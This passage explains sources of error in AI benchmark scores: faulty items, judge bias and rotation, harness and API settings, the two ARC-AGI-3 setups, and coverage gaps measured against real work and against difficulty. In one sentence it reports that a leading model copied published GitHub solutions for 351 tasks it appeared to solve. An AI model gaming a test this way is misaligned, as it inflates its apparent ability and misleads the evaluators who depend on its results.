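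Faults in a benchmark can also change how models rank. Truong and colleagues mention GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which most leading models already scored very highly. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before other researchers corrected the set and second from the top afterwards. The models made so few real mistakes that the faulty questions had largely determined their order.

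Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4%) on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues had used failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find some of the faults, so the repairs may suit those two models slightly better than others. The effect is probably small, since only 39 tasks were suspected solely because of those failures.

### Why more items cannot settle a disagreement between judges

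Judges differ in how strict they are and in which models they prefer. Differences in preference are worse for a ranking. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and then had the same five models judge the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers and those of Gemini 3 Flash the same average, 8.02 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen 5.99 and Gemini 8.68. With 8,000 questions, both judges' averages would be more precise, but the judges would still disagree about whether Gemini is better.

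Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this effect with 350,000 judgments. The 42 systems in the study were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from MT-Bench, two other public benchmarks and a set that Anand built from questions on which systems differ widely.

The analysis uses generalizability theory. With N items, M judges and K repeats, the error in a system's position relative to the others has the variance:

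(system–item)/N + (system–judge)/M + (three-way interaction)/(NM) + (repeats)/(NMK)

Each name in brackets stands for a variance component. The system–judge term has no N in it, because a judge's preference for a system applies to all of that system's answers. Adding items makes the other terms vanish but leaves this one unchanged. With a single judge, the generalizability coefficient therefore can't rise above:

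systems / (systems + system–judge)

This table gives the ceiling for one judge and unlimited items. The first column assumes the judge is drawn at random from a population like the nine judges in the study, and the second uses only the six current models among them.

| Items from | Nine judges | Six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 |
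| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

Three of the nine judges were a deliberately weak one, an older model, and a duplicate, from another provider, of one of the other six. Anand rightly treats the result from those six as the main one, since few people would choose the weak judge today. By convention, 0.8 is the lowest acceptable value. MT-Bench's value of 0.798 has a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.87, so its true value may be on either side of that threshold.

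A ceiling of 0.600 means the system–judge component is two thirds as large as the real differences between systems. Averaging two judges would raise the ceiling to 0.75, and averaging three would raise it to 0.82. With only 30 items, however, reaching 0.8 on MT-Bench takes 25 judges from the nine-judge population, because the system–item term alone accounts for most of the permitted error. It takes five if the population is the six current judges.

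These ceilings also depend on the scoring instructions. When Anand replaced the general 0–5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers (available for some questions), the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 with the same systems, items and eight judges. The ceiling for the six current judges is also 0.798, by coincidence. Better instructions therefore helped about as much as better judges, at no extra cost per judgment.

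Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. All were smaller than 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale, the smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect with the benchmark's 80 questions. This comparison is somewhat strict because it uses the nine-judge population and the general instructions. It also tests whether other judges would agree. A smaller improvement could be enough to show that one named judge prefers the new model, but few readers would be interested in that claim.

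### Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

A judge can instead choose the better of two answers, and judges agree far more on this choice than on how many points an answer deserves. Anand tested this method with four judges and 12 systems, comparing each system with the same baseline model on 24 items. The ceiling rose to 0.986, so one judge was enough. After exclusions, the estimate uses only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.934, is above every ceiling in the table.

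When a grader compares two answers, their order can affect the result. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this type was 7.0 points, so an evaluator who always put the new model first could produce a typical improvement from order alone. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting 8.6 from every result is not an adequate correction. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for order adequately, but it doubles the number of judgments.

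Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. On a set of news summaries that experts had rated, Anand increased the test from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items. The generalizability coefficient rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving well before the largest test.

### Rotating the judges

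Running five judges on every answer takes five times as much grading as running one. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by assigning each answer to one judge, rotating through the five in order, so that each judge grades a fifth of every model's answers. If one judge scores a model 0.5 points above the panel's average and the other four score it 0.125 points below, the differences cancel in the model's total.

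For M judges drawn at random from a panel of P, the judges' contribution to the variance of a score is:

(judge variance/M) × (P − M)/(P − 1)

This is zero when M equals P, whether every judge sees every answer or the judges take turns. Taking turns is better for a fixed budget, because the evaluator can use the saved judgments to grade new answers from the model.

Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller evaluations from their full MT-Bench data, with five judgments per question, and checked how often the top model differed from the one the full panel ranked first.

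| Method | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges for each answer | 27% |
| Judges in rotation | 20% |

On MindEval, a test of mental health support, using a single judge gave a different top model 20% of the time, while the other three methods never did. Most of the benefit there came from using several judges, and rotation added nothing.

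The term is zero in the formula because Zhu and colleagues treat the five judges as fixed. Anand instead treats judges as a sample, so the system–judge term shrinks only as 1/M. Rotation helps in both cases, but it can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares, such as a preference for long answers.

### Prompts, tools and model access

Test settings can change a score even when the grading is perfect. Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that they used different prompts and default temperatures. When it tried different settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences could be due to chance. With 198 questions, a single score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much as runs with different settings.

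Settings matter more for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Internet access can also have a large effect. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to have solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of them.

Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, a service that receives requests from other programs. Many companies offer APIs for openly available models, and Epoch AI considers the choice among them the largest source of variation in results. Some APIs returned empty or incomplete answers. Others had a lower limit on answer length than advertised, which cut off models that needed to reason for longer. One did not apply the setting for reasoning effort, so a model scored the same at all three levels.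 These faults affected new models most, which are the ones people most want to test quickly.

An evaluator who counts failed requests as wrong answers lowers the share of right answers accepted (a). If 5% of requests fail at random, a model with a true success rate of 80% scores 76% on average, however many items the test has. The evaluator can find this error with little effort, and without human grading, by checking the logs for empty and incomplete answers.

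### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, in November 2026. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported a score of 70.3% on the standard setup, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

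ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two test setups. In the standard setup, every developer's model has the same simple interface and keeps only the notes it writes between requests. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Two earlier models show similar gaps between the setups.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
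|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own test, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The setup also changes how much reasoning effort affects the score. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the highest on the standard setup, but about 98% at both on the adapted one.

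OpenAI's position implies that the gap is an error in the standard score and that 7.8% was too low. The company argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup, and that the standard setup discarded reasoning that OpenAI's ordinary customers can keep. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, partly agreed. He accepts general settings that are available to every API user and were not developed for the test, as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark.

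The argument for the standard setup is that a general intelligence should cope without special help, and that a common interface allows a fair comparison between developers. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness made by hand for one known game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The adapted setup behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% contains no solutions to the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with much the same features, so The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in attributing Astra's score to the harness.

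ARC Prize now publishes both scores as measures of different things. Benchmark accuracy, B, depends on the test conditions, so GPT-6.2 Astra has a separate B for each setup, and both scores can be correct. Using either score for a claim about the other setup creates an error of about 30 points. The standard score would underestimate how well the model would do on these games for a company using all the features of OpenAI's API, and the adapted score would overstate its performance in a comparison of how well models manage with only their own notes.

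The choice of setup also affects apparent progress. The score rose by 7.6 points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, but by only 0.1 points on the adapted one, where there was almost no room left to improve.

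## Tasks the benchmark leaves out

Coverage error, G − T, arises when a benchmark omits tasks that matter or gives tasks the wrong weights. Accurate grading and many items make a score more reliable for the kinds of task in the benchmark, but they do not reduce coverage error.

### Sampling frames

A sampling frame is the list from which survey researchers draw a sample. If a pollster wants to know the views of all voters but draws names from a telephone directory, voters who aren't in the directory can't be selected. Calling 10,000 people instead of 1,000 gives a more precise estimate for those in the directory but no information about the rest.

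Benchmark developers often don't state a sampling frame, but their methods imply one. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from past issues in existing code repositories, so they can't include a request to design a new application. Automatic grading narrows the frame further. RealClawBench has 281 tasks from real sessions between developers and agents, but it includes a task only if someone can write a program to check the result. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific agents, describes the trade-off. It keeps requests as they arrived and relies on judges to score the work, which avoids this gap in coverage but makes measurement error more likely.

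A benchmark can also give some tasks too low a chance of selection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used conversations in which users had rated every response from a language model. They drew samples in which responses users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true averages far less than 95% of the time.

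An evaluator who knows each task's chance of selection can correct for unequal chances by weighting each result by one divided by that chance. A task with half the usual chance then counts double. This correction doesn't work for a task with no chance of selection, because there is no result to weight.

Gaps in coverage take several forms, and an evaluator can correct only wrong weights without new data.

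| Gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing type of task | A programming test with no design work | New items |
| Missing level of difficulty | A maths test with easy and hard problems but few in between | New items at that level |
| Missing condition | No tasks that last for days, use other languages or have unclear instructions | New versions of existing items |
| Wrong weights | Legal work is 1% of the test but 40% of the user's work | Reweighting |

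### Changing the weights

If the target domain consists of several groups of tasks, performance over it is:

T = Σ w·p

Here w is a group's share of the target domain, p is the model's success rate on that group, and the weights w add up to 1. In this invented example, a law firm uses a benchmark that consists mostly of programming tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on programming | 80% | 70% |
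| Success rate on document review | 50% | 65% |
| Benchmark score (80% programming, 20% review) | 74% | 69% |
| Score with the firm's weights (20% programming, 80% review) | 56% | 66% |

Model A leads by 5 points on the benchmark, but model B leads by 10 with the firm's weights. The two models would tie if programming made up 60% of the work.

Reweighting can make a score much less precise. If the benchmark has 80 programming items and 20 review items, model A's standard error rises from 4.2 to 9.0 points, because the 20 review items now determine most of the score. The method also assumes that the items in each group resemble the real tasks in that group. If the benchmark contains only short contracts and the firm reviews long ones, reweighting doesn't correct for the difference.

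Suppose that negotiation makes up 30% of the firm's work and the benchmark has no items on it. The formula needs a success rate for negotiation, and no choice of weights can supply one. An evaluator who leaves negotiation out and rescales the other weights to add up to 1 is in effect assuming that the model negotiates as well as it does the other work on average.

### Limits on the effect of missing tasks

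An alternative is to calculate how much the missing tasks could matter. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts by asking what the data show without any assumptions about missing outcomes, and then adds assumptions one at a time. Let u be the missing share of the target domain and M the model's unknown success rate on the missing tasks. If generalized accuracy, G, has the right weights for the rest of the domain, then:

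T = (1 − u)G + uM

M must be between 0 and 1, so T lies between (1 − u)G and (1 − u)G + u, a range whose width is always u. If G is 80% and 30% of the domain is missing, T is between 56% and 86%.

Sampling error in G widens the range. Allowing two standard errors at each end gives a range of about 50% to 92% with 100 items and 55% to 87% with 10,000. Adding more items cannot make it narrower than 30 points.

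Assumptions about the missing tasks can narrow the range. The table leaves out sampling error.

| Assumption | Range for T |
|---|---|
| None | 56% to 86% |
| The success rate on missing tasks is between 40% and 90% | 68% to 83% |
| The model does no better on missing tasks than on the others | 56% to 80% |
| The model does equally well on both | 80% |

Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but make them less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The benchmark's results include no outcomes for the missing tasks, so they cannot refute any of the assumptions in the table.

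A small test of the missing tasks can narrow the range for T more than adding thousands of items like those already in the benchmark. If the model succeeds on 10 of 20 randomly chosen missing tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for M is 30% to 70%. Ignoring sampling error in G, the range for T is then 65% to 77%.

Missing tasks also make comparisons between models uncertain. If one model leads by D on the covered tasks and a share u of the domain is missing, its lead over the whole domain is between (1 − u)D − u and (1 − u)D + u. With a 10-point lead and 30% of the domain missing, the model could be anywhere from 23 points behind to 37 points ahead. Its lead is certain only if u is below D/(1 + D), which is about 9% here. If the models differ by at most 10 points on the missing tasks, the first model stays ahead by 4 to 10 points.

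In Manski's basic case, the researcher samples from the whole population and can count the people whose outcomes are missing. But researchers can't tell from benchmark results how many tasks the developers left out, so they need a separate list of the target tasks to determine u.

### Comparisons with real work

One possible list is O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used it to classify tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which contain 72,342 tasks in total. A language model assigned a sample of the tasks to areas of work and skills, and agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time.

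Most of the benchmark tasks involve computing and mathematics, which account for only 7.6% of US employment. Other areas have few benchmark tasks even though much of their work is digital.

| Area of work | Share of benchmark examples | Share of work that is digital |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 70% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to convenience, because developers favour tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check.

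A large benchmark can still have narrow coverage. WorkArena has 16,833 tasks and covers 26.1% of the areas of work and 22.0% of the skills, while GDPval covers 47.8% of the areas and 58.5% of the skills with 220 tasks. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the areas, or 13 of the 23 job families in the database. The remaining 43.5% is not necessarily u, because job families differ in size and a single example is enough for one to count as covered.

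The choice of task list also affects the result. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) started with 18,796 O\*NET tasks in 923 occupations and kept 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations after selecting for regular computer work. Wang and colleagues counted 5,806 tasks that involve computers. The first study excludes tasks that people do once a month or less, which would rule out preparing annual accounts, where mistakes can be expensive.

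Records of how people use AI can also show which tasks a benchmark leaves out. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) identified six common uses from surveys and usage logs, including summarizing and reviewing work, and selected suitable benchmarks for four of them. But usage logs leave out tasks that people don't yet give to AI.

A benchmark may also contain the right tasks but present them under unrealistic conditions. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the developer described only the problem, sometimes with a minor addition such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark problems contained so little information. When Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark problems to resemble real requests, the success rates of seven models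 fell by 6.4 percentage points on average.

The missing information mattered much more than the casual style. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised success by 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug had no measurable benefit. Part of the 6.4-point drop may be measurement error, because the original tests can require behaviour that the shorter request no longer mentions. Kim and colleagues also used only the first request from each real session, whereas developers can add details later. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second with the realistic requests, but this could be chance because it had been only one point behind second place.

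### Gaps in difficulty

Coverage can also be uneven within one type of task. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of items along a scale from easy (0) to hard (1). The researchers used an item response model to estimate the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks. For tests that don't involve agents, they used results from 12 models of widely varying ability, with up to 32 runs per item.

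Sun and colleagues' first measure, mismatch, is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match a target distribution. The target should reflect the intended use. When nobody has specified one, they use an even spread as a neutral default. Their second measure, the largest gap, is the widest stretch of the scale with no items.

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap |
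|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks have a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight have a gap of at least 0.10. Only HumanEval has both. ScienceQA has the most items and the largest mismatch, so a large test can still give most of its weight to the wrong levels of difficulty.

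Six of the eight benchmarks with large gaps have 50 items or fewer. If item difficulties were drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the largest gap would average about 0.13 for AIME24's 30 items and about 0.03 for HumanEval's 164. AIME24's actual gap is only a little wider than 0.13. HumanEval's is roughly five times its expected average, so the number of items doesn't explain it.

If the difference between two models' success rates changes by at most L for each unit of difficulty, the benchmark's weighting of difficulty levels can change the measured lead by at most L times the mismatch. For MATH-500 with L = 0.5, this limit is about 8 points, so the weighting cannot reverse a true lead of more than 8 points.

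Gaps matter when developers use a benchmark to monitor training. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a gap, repeated runs cannot reveal the improvement, because no item has that difficulty. This worst case cannot occur under the item response model they use to estimate difficulty, in which a more able model does better at every level. Real training can be less regular, but the proof does not establish how often it produces such narrow gains.

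BenchFill, a method for filling gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty, uses a language model to rewrite existing items towards the middle of a gap. Models of known ability then attempt the new versions to show how hard they are, and experts check the final choices. On eight benchmarks, adding three items reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The average was 33%, close to the 35% that perfectly placed items would have achieved. BenchFill doesn't add missing types of task, because rewriting an item changes its difficulty but keeps the type of task the same.

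### Predicting performance on untested tasks

Evaluators can sometimes estimate a model's performance on missing tasks from its results on related ones, much as compilers of temperature records fill gaps in a map using readings from nearby stations. To do this, they need to know how closely results on the missing and related tasks correlate, which they can learn from models that have attempted both.

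The simplest case is a group of tasks with a few results. Kawano and colleagues use partial pooling, which gives the group's own result a weight of σ²/(σ² + d) and gives the remaining weight to a prediction based on all the groups. The term d is the variance of the group's sampling error, and σ² is the variance of the groups' true success rates around their predictions. If σ is 10 points and the group's standard error is 15 points, the group's own result gets a weight of 100/(100 + 225), or 31%. If the group had no results, the estimate would depend entirely on the prediction.

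In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions using results from 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks in 27 datasets. In each round, they used 55 models to estimate the properties of all the items and treated the other ten as new. They also randomly divided the tasks into those a new model could attempt and those it could not.

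The method gives each model one general ability and three further abilities. Each item has a difficulty and a number for how much it depends on each further ability. After every answer from a new model, the method updates its estimate of the model's abilities, then chooses the item that should improve the predictions most. It predicted the new models' accuracy on 112 held-out tasks with a mean absolute error below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 points after 128. Choosing items partly by how many tokens (pieces of text) they use reduced the tokens needed to reach 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000.

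*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) predicts benchmark scores from published total scores instead of individual answers. Its table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the cells contain a score. The method predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Given a model's results on five chosen benchmarks, it predicted the model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. Differences between leading models are often smaller than these median errors.

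These results are useful for saving money on existing benchmarks, but they do not show that a model will succeed on tasks unlike any benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues could predict results on a held-out task because 55 other models had already attempted it. If no model has attempted a task, there is no estimate of how hard it is or which abilities it needs.

Krumdick and colleagues also drew the held-out tasks at random from the same collection as the others and did not keep whole datasets apart, so a held-out task could closely resemble tasks that the new model attempted. They left reasoning models out of the main analysis, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to those models too. A harder test would hold out every task of one broad kind, such as negotiation, but it would still need graded examples of that kind. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that people still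 need to run benchmarks to find out how models handle new kinds of data.

### One general ability or many

Coverage error would be less serious if one general ability determined how well models do at almost everything, and there is considerable evidence for such a pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a single component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. For people taking tests of mental ability, the usual figure is 40% to 60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

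Part of this pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones that are better at everything. But the first component explained even more of the variance, 92%, among eight models released within about a year. Krakauer found that its share fell to 64% when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but that figure comes from only four models, too few to confirm a real decline. The number of components needed also depends on the data. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that it took two, six and eight components to explain 90% of the variance in three tables of scores.

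Even when general ability explains most of the variance in models' scores, predictions for individual tasks can have large errors. Suppose models' scores on some task have a standard deviation of 20 points. If general ability explains 90% of the variance, predictions based on it are typically off by about 6 points, and if it explains 75%, they are off by 10. Among leading models with similar general ability, most of the differences on that task would come from the variance that general ability doesn't explain.

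General ability is also a better guide to how models rank than to how well each will do. In the test by Kim and colleagues, realistic requests lowered the scores of all seven models by 4 to 8 points but changed their order only slightly. The original scores would therefore have predicted most of the ranking but overestimated how well every model handled realistic requests.

Direct evidence also shows that abilities are uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. Models have improved greatly since then, but large differences between tasks remain. In the humanoid robot test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every abacus episode and failed every laundry episode.

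The main disagreement is about why benchmark scores rise together. One general ability or several related abilities can produce exactly the same correlations, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains, so the scores alone cannot show which is responsible. Scores may also rise together because developers work on all the popular benchmarks at once. A general ability should help with untested tasks too, but if developers' choices are the cause, tasks without a popular benchmark may have improved much less. The evidence therefore supports using general ability to narrow the range of likely scores on missing tasks, but not assuming that a model does as well on them as on the tested ones.

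### Coverage and the ability a test names

Whether a benchmark covers the right tasks is separate from its construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability in its name. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a construct as an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning, and validity as how well a test measures it.

A company could test a model on a random sample of all its customer enquiries. Coverage error would be close to zero as long as future enquiries were similar, even if the model answered many of them from memory. The score would be a good estimate of the model's performance at that company but poor evidence of reasoning. A set of new logic puzzles could measure reasoning well but cover almost none of the company's work.

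A benchmark can leave out relevant tasks and also include questions whose answers models have memorized. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the example of a "reasoning" benchmark that contains only arithmetic word problems, leaving out causal and spatial reasoning. If the models also remember the answers, the score is poor evidence even of arithmetic reasoning. Adding causal and spatial problems would fill the coverage gap but wouldn't stop models from answering from memory.

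A claim that a model "can reason" has no definite coverage error until somebody specifies which tasks count as reasoning and how to weight them.

Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluators should publish results for each item, because total scores are not enough to judge what a benchmark covers or what causes success on it. They suggest looking for items on which success has little or no relation to success on the rest of the test, since these may depend on something other than the intended ability. Users could also apply their own weights to the item results.

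## How choosing benchmark items differs from placing weather stations

Weather stations and benchmark items are usually not random samples, and both are most numerous where data are easy to collect. Stations are plentiful in North America, Europe and south-eastern Australia, as Brohan and colleagues note, while observations of the Southern Ocean are sparse. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source code repositories, where past issues and their solutions were already public.

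Weather stations and benchmarks both measure differences more reliably than absolute levels. Subtracting a station's normal (its long-term average) from its reading removes the effect of its altitude and of some measurement practices. For example, averaging two readings a day gives a different result from averaging readings taken every minute, but the normal contains the same difference, so it cancels. Similarly, a paired comparison, which tests two models on the same benchmark items, cancels the difficulty that an item has for both models.

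The cancellation is less dependable for items because an item can be hard for one model and easy for another, whereas a station's altitude is the same every year. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares nine pairs of models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, whose questions fall into 14 subjects. For the median pair, allowing for correlation within subjects multiplied the variance of the score difference by 1.88. For two pairs the factors were 6.7 and 31.5, because the gap between the models came mainly from particular subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, a correlation of only 0.036 produces a factor above 30. Fourteen subjects are too few to estimate such correlations precisely.

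| | Weather stations | Benchmark items |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Area of the Earth's surface | No agreed weights |
| Correlation | Predictable from distance | Estimated from models' results |
| Complete data for testing coverage | Reanalysis maps | None |
| Reasons for selection | Mainly access and history | Convenience, and often models' failures |
| Response to being measured | None from the weather | Developers may train on the items or towards them |

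### Weights, neighbours and complete maps

A global mean temperature is by definition an average over area, so a grid box's size determines its weight. Tasks have no equivalent of area to determine their weights. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested models' command of 30 languages and reported each language separately, so anyone who wants a single average has to choose the weights. Weighting languages equally would count Finnish, with 5.5 million speakers, as much as Spanish, with 560 million, while weighting by number of speakers would count it about a hundredth as much.

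The choice of weights affects scores. When Qiu gave every eligible repository in SWE-bench Verified an equal chance of selection, the average score was 3 to 4 points lower than on the full set of tasks, where repositories with more tasks carry more weight. Neither weighting is the natural one, since the number of tasks from a repository depends on how many suitable issues the benchmark's developers found there.

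Compilers of temperature records can use the distance between two places to get a good estimate of how closely their temperatures are correlated, even if one place has never had a thermometer. An evaluator has to estimate the correlation between tasks from models' results. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between questions on the same rule averaged 0.90 across 30 models, so the whole benchmark provided only as much information as about 130 independent questions. For a score of 75%, accounting for this correlation widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5 points.

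The correlation between items can also change with the model being tested, whereas temperature correlations vary by region and season but don't depend on the thermometer's manufacturer. For 129 coding systems on SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that the correlation between tasks from the same repository mostly lay between 0.007 and 0.073. For groups of 20 tasks, the lower value multiplies the variance by 1.1 and the higher one by 2.4.

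It isn't always clear which tasks are neighbours, either. Tasks from the same repository were similar in large part because they were similarly difficult. After Qiu allowed for difficulty, the median correlation fell from 0.034 to 0.012. On MATH-500, grouping problems by subject and level gave a correlation of 0.40, although the problems had no known common source. Keeping the same mix of subjects and levels in every draw removed the extra variation. An evaluator who saw only the 0.40 correlation might have blamed shared sources for variation that came from the mix of subjects and levels.

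Similarities between items learned from old models can also be misleading for new ones. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 study of methods that use earlier models' results to choose a small set of items. None of the methods consistently did better than choosing items at random once the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones.

Compilers of temperature records test their coverage by deleting boxes from a complete reanalysis map. An evaluator can run a similar test only within an existing collection of tasks. Qiu, for instance, repeatedly drew 40 tasks and compared their average with the result on all 500. This shows how well 40 tasks represent the 500, but not how well they represent tasks outside the collection, just as deleting stations from a map of Europe can't show how well the rest represent the world. A reanalysis can be wrong where observations are few, but physical laws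 connect the temperature of an unobserved place to conditions around it, and nobody has comparable laws for tasks.

### Why correlation has opposite effects

Five stations in one grid box and five variants of one maths problem are both groups of similar measurements. Yet a higher correlation generally makes the stations' average more accurate and the items' average less accurate. If each measurement has a variance of 1, the formulas for the error variance are:

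Stations: r(1 − r) / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Items: (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

Here n is the number of stations, m is the number of items, and r and ρ are the correlations within the group. With five units, the same factor appears in both formulas, but it divides the variance for stations and multiplies it for items.

| | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor, 1 + 4 × correlation | 1.8 | 4.2 |
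| Error variance, five stations | 0.16/1.8 = 0.09 | 0.16/4.2 = 0.04 |
| Error variance, five items | 0.20 × 1.8 = 0.36 | 0.20 × 4.2 = 0.84 |
| Equivalent number of independent items | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The product r(1 − r) is 0.16 for both correlations, so the factor alone explains the difference between the two station results.

The reason is that the two averages estimate different things. Each measurement is the sum of a long-run average, a deviation the whole group shares, and an individual deviation. If the total variance is 1, the shared deviation has a variance equal to the correlation, and the individual deviation has the rest. For stations, the shared deviation is that month's weather in the box, which the compilers want to know, so only the individual deviations cause error. For items, the shared deviation is how much easier or harder this problem is than the average problem. The evaluator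 wants the average over all problems, so the shared deviation is an error, and averaging five variants of the same problem doesn't reduce it. With a correlation of 0.8, the error variance is 0.84, of which 0.80 comes from the shared deviation and 0.04 from the individual deviations.

In the station formula from *Estimating sampling errors in large-scale temperature averages* (Jones, Osborn and Briffa, 1997), the error also depends on how much the box average varies. With five stations, the error is largest at a correlation of about 0.3 and falls to zero at zero correlation, because the average of a box made up of unrelated places hardly changes. By contrast, the error variance for a plain average of five stations is (1 − r)/5, which always falls as the correlation, r, rises.

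Whether highly correlated measurements are useful depends on whether the goal is to estimate a broad average or one local value. Five such stations in one box are a poor sample for estimating the global mean, but five such variants of a benchmark item are a good way to find out how well a model handles that particular problem.

Qiu's results on SWE-bench Verified include a case between these extremes. Forty tasks from two repositories were only as informative as about 26 random tasks. But with five tasks from each of eight repositories, the standard deviation was 4% smaller than for random tasks. Only ten repositories had enough tasks to be eligible, so eight of them covered most of the differences between repositories.

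### Items kept because models fail them

Developers often test items on current models and keep the ones the models get wrong. The 100 multiple-choice items in *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, are the half of a larger pool on which the evaluated models did worst. The paper calls this a standard approach, because easy items no longer distinguish leading models.

Selection of this kind makes the models look worse than they are if the evaluator scores them on the same answers used to choose the items. Suppose five models each have a 50% chance of answering any of 200 equally hard items correctly. The 100 items with the fewest correct answers will be, on average, those that at most two models got right. The models' average score on these items is 31%, but it will be about 50% if they attempt them again. A sixth model of the same ability that was not used in the selection would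 also score about 50%, and so seem 19 points better than the others. Choosing the weather stations that read coldest last July would have the same effect, because they would probably be closer to their normal temperatures this July even if the climate had not changed.

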